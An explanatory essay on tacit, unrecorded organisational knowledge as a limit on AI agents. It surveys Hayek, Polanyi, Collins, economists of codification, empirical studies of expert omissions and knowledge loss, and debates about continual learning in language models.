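# Unrecorded tacit context as a bottleneck for capable AI agents

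## What is tacit context?

Tacit context is knowledge that people in a particular workplace, project or community use but that is not written in any record an AI agent can access. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that depends on such knowledge. After a merger, a human resources employee has to work out the service dates of a group of staff, meaning the day from which the firm counts each person's employment. The calculation is trivial, but the facts it requires are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and people who have since left. Some of these sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and the deadline is close, so the employee has to think about whom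 to approach first.

Barres and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Mercor and at Copenhagen Business School, use the case to distinguish technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains hard once the worker has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people. A complex engineering problem with a complete specification has plenty of technical difficulty and hardly any organisational difficulty. The service dates are the reverse, and designing a clinical trial for a new drug has a lot of both. Most tests of AI models provide the objective, inputs and authority at the start, and fewer than a quarter of the prominent tests that Barres and colleagues surveyed are said to include any organisational condition.

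Tacit context is one source of difficulty in organisations, along with authority, timing and clashing interests. An employee who knew the right date for every person on the list might still need a director's signature. Scholars were writing about tacit knowledge long before AI agents existed, and they meant rather different things by it.

### Knowledge of time and place

In an argument against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) drew attention to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He distinguished it from scientific knowledge, the general rules that a panel of well-chosen experts could hold between them, which people tend to equate with all knowledge. In his examples, a shipper makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, and someone in a factory knows that a machine stands idle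 or that there is surplus stock to draw on when supplies stop. Hayek also noted how much people have to learn in an occupation after their theoretical training.

Knowledge like this exists only in scattered pieces that are incomplete and often contradictory, and no one person has all of them. A head office cannot solve this by collecting statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

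Any single piece of local knowledge can be put into words. A shipper, for example, could say which steamer sails half empty. But there are many such facts, spread among many people, and the steamer may have sailed by the time the head office hears about it. Hayek proposed leaving the decision to the "man on the spot" and sending him the little he needs to know from elsewhere, mostly through prices. A firm that uses an AI agent faces a similar choice. It can give the agent the local knowledge, or it can leave the decision with the employee who already has that knowledge.

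### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", which became his best-known line. He had made the argument a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). For example, a cyclist knows how to stay upright but can't say how, and may have no explanation, or an entirely wrong one, and still be able to ride.

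In Polanyi's explanation, people can be aware of something either by attending to it or by relying on it while they attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on the many small muscular acts that make it up. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and a word repeated twenty times with close attention to the lips and tongue loses its meaning. So people know the parts of a skill only through the whole that the parts serve, and they have little to say when they try to describe the parts.

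Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables very briefly and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when asked which syllables those were, they picked the wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect expertise by interview, because an interviewer would have got a false answer with no sign that it was false. Polanyi saw the same pattern in professional work. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless to them until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to class new insects reliably.

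Polanyi considered two objections. The first is that motion studies put a skill into words by breaking the movement into its elements. He granted that they recover some of the elements and that this can help in training, but they leave out the knack of combining them, and the performer had the skill before anyone studied it. The second is that people teach skills all the time, so they must be able to put them into words. He replied that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the instruction to the act, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. This reply seems right, and it is hopeful because it suggests that knowledge nobody can state may still pass from one person to another through example and practice. Attempts to train models on recorded behaviour depend on something similar being true of machines.

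Polanyi also argued that every statement needs someone to understand it, and that all understanding is tacit. If so, every document relies partly on tacit knowledge, and the word "tacit" no longer distinguishes one piece of knowledge from another.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins complained of Polanyi's "tendency to mystify". Collins was interested in how knowledge passes between people, and had studied how scientists learnt to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, based on what keeps it from being stated.

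In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later told his reviewers that *relational* tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or the person who knows may not realise what the other person needs, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Suppose, in the merger case, that one firm replaced its payroll system years ago, and the new system recorded the changeover date as every employee's start date. The benefits administrator knows this and would readily say so, but it has never occurred to her that anyone would take those dates at face value. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.

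*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Doctors use it at work when they tap a patient's chest and judge by touch and sound what lies beneath. Collins thinks science could in principle describe such abilities explicitly, even though the people who have them cannot.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group. In Collins's example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) brings out the oddness of the claim that this knowledge is located in society and the individual lives off it as a parasite. Offices have plenty of this knowledge too, such as how blunt a letter to an old client may be, or which breaches of the expenses policy everyone overlooks.

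Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but forecasts that the collective kind will resist this "as far as we can foresee". He says that some genius may explain the social tomorrow, and that he uses the social to explain other things without explaining it. His observation that the three kinds usually occur together, and feel exactly alike to the person who lacks them, is more secure. A newcomer who gets a job wrong cannot tell from the failure whether they lacked a fact that nobody mentioned or a standard that nobody could have put into words.

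Whether machines can have tacit knowledge is still disputed. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgements formed in conversations within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models cannot currently access those conversations. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. These claims can both be right, because a model may implicitly represent the rules of English but have no information about what researchers in one laboratory privately think of another's results. Tacit context concerns what a model never had the chance to learn, so Budding's argument does not show that models have it.

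### Why people leave things unwritten

The economists' approach to tacit knowledge may be more useful for understanding office work. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) suspected that writers were calling knowledge tacit when it was merely uncodified, meaning that nobody had set it down in words, numbers or code that someone else could use.

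Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes how Cowan and colleagues divide knowledge into three kinds: what people have articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what cannot be articulated. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and focus almost entirely on the second, which they find can arise in several ways. Sometimes a group has a "codebook", an authoritative written standard, but its members know it so well that they never open it. A visitor sees no manual and wrongly concludes that the group works by tacit knowledge. In other cases there is no codebook because nobody has disagreed about what to do, so nobody has needed one. They think this is common in large organisations. If a disagreement does arise, somebody with authority may settle it and write the rule down. Where nobody has that authority, the group tends to rely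 on a guru.

On their account, whether people write something down depends on how much effort they expect it to take and how much benefit they expect from it. In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) divide codification into three steps: building a model of the matter, creating a language for it and writing the messages. Most people think of only the last step as writing something down. Upkeep takes further effort, because each new entry has to fit with the old ones. Kimble reports the view that this effort is increasingly worthwhile for something stable, such as a physical process, and less so where the shared understanding keeps shifting. If that is right, tacit context should accumulate around exceptions, one-off deals and recently changed arrangements, and the merger is all three.

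In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) objected to treating knowledge about the world and skill as the same thing, because a skill can seldom be written down without losing something. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early knowledge management efforts recorded how the company thought work should be done but ignored how employees actually did it, which turned out to be vital. People may also choose not to write things down, because a private vocabulary gives a group some power over outsiders and rivals can more easily copy what a firm has documented.

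These objections seem sound for skills, but the economists' account still looks right for plain facts. Anyone in the benefits office could record the payroll changeover in one sentence, but nobody has had a reason to.

The reasons can change, though. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, notes that the technologies of codification keep improving and that the boundary between the tacit and the codifiable moves with them. Agents could move it further by making records both more useful and easier to produce. A note that saves one new colleague ten minutes is hardly worth writing, but it may be well worth writing if an agent will handle every such case from now on, and a language model can draft it from the recording of a meeting. The amount of tacit context in a firm therefore depends partly on who the firm expects to read its records.

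### How an agent gets information

A language model first gets information from training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, using an enormous body of text. Training gives the model information about what a service date is and how merger agreements usually treat one, but almost none about the particular firm. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper on software work at Yahoo, points out that further training on public text cannot close this gap, because the missing information is by definition private to the organisation.

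A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so anything it didn't learn in training has to come in through the context window, the text it can read at one time while it works. Developers have enlarged these windows from thousands of tokens (pieces of words) to millions, but they remain finite, and Bakal cites research in which models did worse as the window filled with redundant or irrelevant text. Giving a model ten years of company email is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the one message it needs.

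An agent can add text to its context window in several ways. It can use tools to search a document store, open a file or query a database. It can read stored notes, including instruction files that employees wrote for it, packaged procedures known as "skills", and notes it saved from earlier jobs. It can also ask a person a question and wait for the reply, if it has a way to reach that person and some idea that there is a question to ask.

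Bakal compares an agent without this knowledge to a newly hired engineer. Both guess at conventions and break rules they have never heard of, and correcting them takes a senior colleague's time. The engineer remembers the correction the next week, but the agent keeps it only if someone, or the agent itself, records it where the agent will look again.

### A scale of five steps

We can order these accounts by what an agent would have to do to acquire a piece of knowledge. The examples in the table extend the merger case.

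| Step | In the merger | What an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated in a document | The handbook has a rule for counting service | Permission to open the document, and a search that finds it |
| 2. Implied by scattered records | No file gives one man's true start date, but an old payslip and a transfer letter together fix it | Access to all the records involved, a reason to look, and the ability to join them |
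| 3. Known to a person who would say it if asked | The administrator knows about the payroll changeover | A channel to that person, and a question that brings the fact out |
| 4. Shown only in behaviour | A veteran of the department spots doubtful files at a glance and cannot say how | Many examples of the behaviour, or practice with correction |
| 5. Held by a group and by no single member | What the merged workforce will accept as fair | A continuing part in the life of the group, or people who judge on its behalf |

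Knowledge at step 1 is tacit context only if the agent can't open the document. If the merger agreement is confidential and the agent has no access to it, the clause is codified knowledge for the lawyers but tacit context for the agent. Agents may have an advantage over people when they do have access, because a search tool can find a manual that a group stopped opening years ago as easily as one in daily use.

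Step 2 covers hidden facts, which the answer depends on and other records imply, but which no question or document states. Step 3 covers most of what Cowan and colleagues wrote about, along with Collins's mismatched saliences. Secrets fit the scale badly because the person who keeps one could easily state it but will not, so the agent needs that person's consent.

The largest jump is from step 3, where knowledge is merely unrecorded, to step 4, where its holder can show it in skill but cannot put it into words. Polanyi's bedside diagnosis belongs at step 4. The shock experiment suggests that people cannot always tell whether they are able to state what they know, and an expert may sincerely offer a rule that he does not follow in practice.

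Hayek's dispersed knowledge differs from step 5. In both cases no single mind holds all of it, but someone holds each piece of Hayek's knowledge, so an agent that could question everyone in the firm quickly enough would collect it all. That agent still would not learn what the merged workforce will accept as fair, because the employees themselves will find that out only by reacting to the decision and to one another.

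Knowledge also moves along the scale. When the administrator answers an email about the payroll changeover and someone files the reply, that knowledge moves from step 3 to step 1. If she retires before anyone asks, it moves to step 2 at best, and if the old records are gone too, it is lost.

### Lacking a fact and reasoning badly

Hayek wrote that if we have all the relevant information, a settled set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic". His point was that nobody in a real economy is ever in that position. His distinction can also be used to separate failures of reasoning from failures caused by missing knowledge, which look the same from outside.

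Suppose two agents report the wrong service date for the same employee. The first had the handbook and the merger agreement open but reasoned badly, overlooking a clause in the agreement that overrides the handbook. The second read every file correctly and applied every rule in the right order, but it took the start date from a payroll system without knowing that the start dates there are wrong. You can tell these failures apart by adding the missing fact to the context window and running the job again. If the answer is now correct, the agent lacked that fact, and if it is still wrong with all the facts in context, the reasoning is at fault.

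The test works best when a document either states the fact outright or gives no hint of it. In between, missing context is hard to separate from weak reasoning. If an agent could have inferred a hidden fact from the payslip and the letter but didn't, supplying that fact will still correct its answer, even though the failure was partly one of reasoning. Failing to ask a question can also be partly a failure of reasoning. The agent that never wrote to the administrator did lack a fact, but a more capable one might have noticed that several hundred people had all apparently joined the firm on the same day, and wondered why.

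## How much of what people know is never written down?

Consultants and software companies usually answer this question with a percentage. The most common claim is that 80% of a company's know-how is in employees' heads. Others say 90% or 95%, and a figure of 42% comes from a survey. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for storing a firm's knowledge in a form that AI systems can act on, starts from the claim that tacit knowledge is "the majority of what makes organizations effective".

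### Where the percentages come from

The 80% figure seems to have no study behind it. QI Macros' *Knowledge Management* quotes an article in *Training* magazine about "the 80 percent of every company's know-how that walks out the door" each day, and the article mentions the number in passing, as if readers already knew it. KMWorld's *The third place of knowledge management* repeats the 95% figure, admits to having "no idea" how anyone calculated it, and adds that it rings true to people who have worked as consultants. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* supports its "majority" by citing two well-known books, by Nonaka and Takeuchi and by Davenport and Prusak, on how firms convert tacit knowledge and why the most useful part resists formal statement. The books give reasons to think such knowledge matters, but they don't measure how much of it there is. Polanyi never estimated a proportion either,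 as IDC's *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026) points out.

*Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?* (Mancini, 2010) gives a good reason to be wary of all such figures. John Mancini, who ran AIIM, a trade association for information managers, had often told audiences that 90% of corporate memory exists on paper. He and other speakers credited this to a 1998 study by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. When someone at a seminar asked for the original, Mancini found many references to the study but no copy. He offered a year's free membership to anyone who could send him one, and the same again for the source of another popular claim, that 80% of the information in organisations is unstructured. The 90% figure for paper was circulating alongside claims that 90% of a firm's knowledge was in people's heads.

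Some of these numbers may originally have been estimates of something else. Joining Dots' *The Information Challenge* (2005) reports a 2002 paper in which the research firm Gartner put more than 80% of companies' digitised information on individual hard drives and in personal files. All of that information was already recorded, but colleagues couldn't get at it. Gartner also estimated that employees get 50 to 75% of their relevant information directly from other people. That is a share of what they pick up at work, and some of it was presumably also written down.

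According to Panopto's *Inefficient Knowledge Sharing Costs Large Businesses $47 Million Per Year* (2018), 42% of institutional knowledge is "unique to the individual", meaning that an employee acquired it for their current role and no co-worker shares it. Panopto concludes that colleagues cannot do 42% of an absent employee's job. Panopto, which sells software for recording and searching workplace videos, worked with the pollster YouGov to survey 1,001 American employees online. They all had at least five years' experience and worked for organisations with 200 or more staff.

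The 42% figure measures how far colleagues share knowledge, not whether anyone has written it down. An accountant may have thoroughly documented a process that only she understands, while ten of her colleagues may share a habit that appears in no manual. The true unwritten share could therefore be well above or well below 42%. The survey also relies on employees' own estimates, and people are poorly placed to judge what their colleagues know. The same respondents' estimates of lost time suggest some caution. In Panopto's *How Much Time Is Lost To Knowledge Sharing Inefficiencies At Work?*, they report spending about 5 hours a week waiting for colleagues who have the knowledge they need, 8 hours searching for it and nearly 6 hours duplicating other people's work. Unless those hours overlap a great deal, they add up to close to half the working week. A third of the sample worked in learning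 and development, and so had more reason than most to think that firms neglect the subject.

The figures change further as people repeat them. ZOAK's *The Company Brain Era*, a consultancy's page about AI, puts the 42% next to a claim that 80% of what an employee knows is never written down. It gives the cost to a large American firm as $4.5 million a year. Panopto's estimate was $47 million, of which only $4.5 million was the cost of slow onboarding. Workplace Insight's *Employees use only fraction of their knowledge at work* covers a report from Starmind, which also sells software, estimating that departing employees hand over about a third of their knowledge. In research on training, Clardy (2018), in *70-20-10 and the Dominance of Informal Learning*, examined five bodies of literature that all seem to show that at least 70% of learning at work is informal, but described the claim as "a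 fact in search of evidence".

### Why nobody can count what a firm knows

Better surveys would not tell us what percentage of knowledge is unwritten, because knowledge does not come in units that can be counted. The benefits administrator in the merger case knows that the payroll changeover overwrote everyone's start date. That could count as one piece of knowledge or as several hundred, one for each employee with a wrong date. She also knows that the meeting-room door sticks and that the finance director is taller than the receptionist. Almost everything she knows is unwritten if facts like these count, but the share might be small if we include only facts that somebody has needed for a decision.

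Much of what people know does not exist as separate facts until someone asks. KMWorld's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of a person who can say which way is north. They can work out the answer when they need it, without storing a fact about north and updating it at every turn. They can work out any number of similar answers in the same way, so there is no sensible total from which to calculate the share that is never written down.

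The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. A firm with ten years of email has written down an enormous amount by volume of text, but if we measure information by the harm its loss would do, one sentence about payroll may matter more than the whole archive. The definition of "tacit" matters just as much. Polanyi thought all understanding rests on something tacit, which would make the answer 100% everywhere. Cowan and colleagues preferred to count only what people could write down but have not, and that amount will depend on how much each firm benefits from writing things down.

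Some researchers have avoided the problem by measuring a narrower, clearly defined unit, such as the steps in an operation, the labour hours needed to build an aircraft or the revenue from a sales call. None of them measures the knowledge of a whole firm, but their results can be interpreted.

### What experts leave out when they explain

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for getting experts to describe how they do a job. An analyst usually lets the expert describe the task freely, then goes back over it, asking what the expert was looking for at each point, what the alternatives were and how the expert chose between them. Comparing the free description with the full list of steps shows how much the expert left out.

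Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach a procedure in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*. They filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed these surgeons and three others, and combined the answers into a list of 46 items: 27 actions, 5 decisions and 14 pieces of clinical knowledge. While teaching, the filmed surgeons had omitted on average 51% of the actions, 73% of the decisions and 71% of the clinical knowledge. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time.

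An earlier experiment from the same university gave a similar result. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary shunt in the femoral artery. Those who did so unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Results like these are the source of the common claim that experts leave out about 70% of what they do. The usual explanation, much like Polanyi's account of the cyclist, is that a practised surgeon no longer attends to each decision.

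The samples are tiny, and 73% of five decisions is between three and four. The surgeons' own answers under questioning also supplied the standard for judging what they had left out, so the list could include only what at least one of the six could put into words. How the membrane feels under the scalpel just before it gives way would be missing unless one of them managed to describe it. Questioning also helped the surgeons individually, raising the average share of the list that each covered in the interview from 44% to 66%.

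In *Percentage of Procedural Knowledge Acquired as a Function of the Number of Experts*, Chao and Salvendy (1994) avoided the circularity by recording what six expert programmers did while fixing faulty programs, then checking the programmers' explanations against the recordings. A single programmer's account covered about 41% of the actions in diagnosing a fault, 53% of those in debugging and 29% of those in interpreting the program. Combining all six accounts raised the figures to 87%, 88% and 62%, since other programmers explained much of what any one of them left out. The 12 to 38% that none of them explained is about the closest thing to an estimate of unstatable knowledge in office work, but it comes from six people and a few tasks, and better questions might have reduced it.

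### What firms lose when people go

Another approach is to look at what goes wrong when a firm loses someone. Economists study sudden deaths because these are unrelated to how the firm was doing. Ordinary departures are poor evidence because people tend to leave firms that are already in trouble.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) tracks small German firms after about 34,000 unexpected employee deaths. The surviving colleagues' wages rose, as did their chances of staying with the firm, and the effect lasted for years. If firms could immediately hire equally good replacements, the deaths should not have affected what they paid everyone else. The effect was concentrated among colleagues in the same occupation as the person who died, so employers evidently believed that these people had something outsiders lacked. It was also stronger where few workers with the right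 skills were available nearby, which suggests that an ordinary shortage of skill mattered as well as knowledge of the particular firm. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, as one would expect if their work had depended on that person.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied how the sudden, early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their co-authors. The co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The drop was larger for co-authors whose topics were closer to the dead scientist's, but physical closeness made little difference. If the survivors had lost laboratory know-how that people pick up by working side by side, colleagues in the same building should have suffered most, so they seem instead to have missed the scientist's ideas.

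Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) found a larger effect among American inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*. Eight years after an inventor died, co-inventors were earning 4% less and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations from later patents. The losses came mainly from close, long-standing teams. Much of what such a team knows is probably how to work with one another, which a survivor cannot use with a new partner.

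The 5 to 8% is the net effect of losing a colleague's knowledge, reputation, connections and influence. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin reported that after a star scientist's death, outsiders published more in the star's field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. This suggests that the star had been keeping newcomers away.

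Firms can lose know-how even while the workers who held it are still alive. A manufacturer normally needs fewer hours of labour for each aircraft as it builds more of them. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner, where labour hours per aircraft fell as expected and then rose again when orders slumped in the 1970s. A standard learning curve, in which experience only accumulates, cannot produce that pattern. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, or 39% in a year. Some of this loss came from layoffs and some from skills fading through disuse, but aircraft data alone cannot fully separate the two. Experience also carried over only partially when Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft.

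How fast firms forget is still uncertain. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that the American yards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War lost 25% of their experience each month. At that rate only about 3% would remain after a year, which is hard to believe. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) studied the same yards and estimated a monthly loss of between 3.6 and 5.7%, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds after a year, much as at Lockheed.

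The best evidence on the other side comes from a car factory. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses records of defects at each stage of assembly for nearly 200,000 cars from one plant. When the plant began building new models, defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. When a second shift then started work, its defect rate began at about the level the first shift had reached by then. If the learning had been in the heads and hands of the first shift, the second should have started with a high rate and gone through the same improvement. Stations with many defects on one shift also tended to have many on the other, despite being staffed by different people, and absenteeism had only a small effect.

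Levitt and colleagues concluded that the learning had become part of the plant, in its equipment and procedures. Knowledge can therefore be kept outside people's heads without anyone writing it down. If a worker finds that a panel keeps catching and an engineer moves the bracket, the next worker benefits without knowing there was ever a problem. Whether this happens probably depends on the kind of work. The plant repeated the same operations thousands of times, logged every defect and employed engineers to act on the log. A benefits office that handles one merger a decade has no comparable way to build what it learns into its equipment or procedures. Lockheed, which built a few dozen very complicated aircraft a year at its busiest, falls somewhere in between.

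### What colleagues learn by asking

A death or a layoff takes away everything a person brought to the job. Researchers can find out how much of that is transferable knowledge by trying to pass it on to someone else. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) did this in an experiment with several hundred phone sales agents at an American call centre. The setting suits this because revenue per call is a clean measure of each agent's performance, and some agents sold far more than others doing the same job.

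For four weeks, some sales agents had structured meetings with a partner the researchers had picked at random. Each agent filled in a worksheet about their own difficulties and asked the partner for advice. Other pairs had no meetings but could win rewards based on their joint sales, which gave each partner a reason to help the other. A third group had both, and a control group had neither. The meetings raised sales by more than 20%, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Rewards without meetings also raised sales, but only while the rewards lasted.

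The meetings probably worked mainly because good sellers knew things they were willing and able to tell a colleague a few feet away, but the colleague had not asked until somebody arranged a meeting. The firm had been losing a good deal of revenue because these conversations weren't happening. The meetings may also have worked partly by making people feel watched or encouraged, but that would not explain why the improvement outlasted the meetings by months, or why agents gained most from meeting with a strong seller.

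In *Hivemind*, a design for letting employees' AI agents exchange notes, Sundaresan (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that most unshared knowledge goes unshared without anyone intending it. People do not know who could use what they know, nothing prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to stop and explain. Some workers do withhold knowledge deliberately, but in the call centre the main obstacle came from those who needed to ask.

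### Rules, farms and lasers

Much unwritten knowledge cannot be measured through sales or labour hours, but workers sometimes show how much there is by refusing to use it. In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what the regulations and their job descriptions require and nothing more. Work usually slows sharply, because the written rules do not fully describe the job.

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) describes a long dispute at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, in which workers went back to the engineers' procedures and gave up the quicker methods they had devised over the years. *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas, 2008) used resale data to estimate the cost of the company's labour troubles. Machines from the affected plants were resold sooner and for less, and the lost quality came to at least $400 million. That figure includes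 the effects of carelessness and resentment as well as the loss of shop-floor methods. The damage from any work-to-rule can have the same mix of causes, since workers who want to do harm can usually find a way to do it while obeying a sensible rule.

Scott was mainly interested in governments whose tidy schemes for farms, forests and cities failed because they ignored what local people knew. He called this practical knowledge *mētis*, after the Greek word for cunning. In a Malaysian village where Scott lived, red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An elderly neighbour knew that black ants would lay their eggs in dried palm fronds, so he let them do so, leant the fronds against the tree and waited for the eggs to hatch. The black ants then drove the red ones out. This technique took years of watching ants to discover, though it is easy to explain. A lot of *mētis* seems to be similarly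 hard to discover and to apply only in a small area, so nobody who writes manuals has come across it. Scott also describes skills that people cannot put into words, such as a harbour pilot's feel for the local currents. His cases are mostly disasters, chosen for that reason, so they show that ignoring local knowledge can be ruinous but give little idea of how often an outsider with a good plan would manage well without it.

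Scientific papers are a harder test, because they are supposed to include everything a competent reader needs to repeat the work. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied the attempts of several British laboratories to copy a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He reported that none of them succeeded using only what they had read, or with help from an intermediary who had never built a working one. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built one, but some laboratories with such contact still failed.

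One of the missing details was that the leads from a large, heavy capacitor to the laser's electrodes had to be short, or the laser would not work. The natural place for a heavy component is the bottom of the apparatus, but that makes the leads too long. Builders who had seen a working laser mounted the capacitor higher up, in an awkward position, because the other laboratory had done so. At first neither side knew that the position mattered. An interviewer who asked the original builders to list everything important would not have heard about the leads, although the reason took only one line to write down once someone had worked it out.

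Collins found an even longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating once set ringing, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could match their results. A group from Glasgow finally did so after the two teams had spent time in each other's laboratories. The Glasgow group learned, among other things, how to grease the thread that held the sapphire, which one of the Russians did with grease from his own skin.

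These studies cover a few laboratories working at the limits of what was possible, where unwritten knowledge should be most plentiful. Today a laboratory that needs a laser buys one. The manufacturer decides how long the leads should be, and that knowledge is now built into the equipment, as it was in the car plant.

### What the evidence allows

On the five-step scale, the surgeons' omissions and the call-centre advice belong at step 3, knowledge that someone will state if asked the right question. The programmers' unexplained actions are probably a mixture of step 3 and step 4, where people can only show what they know. The laser is also a mixture, since builders at first showed the lead length without knowing it and later could state it. Deaths and forgetting combine steps 3, 4 and 5 with losses unrelated to knowledge, though the inventors' long-standing teams look like step 5, knowledge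 that belongs to a group. Gartner's 80% on personal drives is step 1 for the drive's owner and out of reach for everyone else. None of these studies covers step 2, because nobody checked whether the missing knowledge could have been worked out from existing records.

This evidence supports quite different conclusions about the size of the problem. Someone who thinks it is small can point out that people leave firms all the time and the firms carry on. New hires in Panopto's own survey took up to six months to settle into a job, which is slow but which a firm can survive. Scientists whose co-authors died lost less than a tenth of their output, and the car plant's second shift lost nothing. Someone who thinks the problem is large can cite the surgeons, the call centre and the British laboratories. No study supports the claim that 80% of a firm's knowledge is tacit, and it is hard to see how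 one could. There is also little evidence that most unwritten knowledge can't be put into words, since in almost every case where researchers asked persistently, or put the right people in a room together, they drew out a good part of it.

The reassuring results depend on help from other workers, which an agent may not have. A dead worker's replacement learns the job from the remaining colleagues, and the second shift started in a factory where the first had already fixed the problems. An agent that has only the documents is closer to the British laboratories with their journal articles. They had nearly all the relevant knowledge, but the laser did not work until the leads were short enough.

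## What would it mean for context, and not reasoning, to be the bottleneck?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Each item is a small game without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with testing software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

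That same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Many users similarly complain that they can give a model a very hard task but can't employ it as they would a colleague.

Tacit context is one possible explanation. A player of *ARC-AGI-3* can discover everything that matters by playing, but an agent can't safely find out by trial and error what a longtime client will tolerate. A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise performance most if the others stayed fixed. Context is therefore the bottleneck for a job if telling today's model what the staff know would help more than giving the same files to a better model. People who work on AI disagree about whether context is the bottleneck,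 and those who say it is missing don't all mean the same thing.

### Learning on the job

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, and he could not get similar improvement by rewriting a model's instructions. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures" and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

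He compares written feedback to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Another of Patel's examples involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which replaces a long session with a summary when its context window fills up. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. That reason was a plain fact, and a comment in the code would have preserved it. Playing the saxophone, by contrast, is at step 4 of the five-step scale, among things people can only show. Patel treats both as failures to learn, but better notes would fix only the programming problem.

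In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel put more weight on the effort of teaching a model. A biologist had told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need its own training. She learns such tasks without anyone designing training for each one.

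Patel thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to improve lastingly from experience after training has ended. If he is right, a firm that carefully writes everything down will still be disappointed, and AI developers will have to fix the problem.

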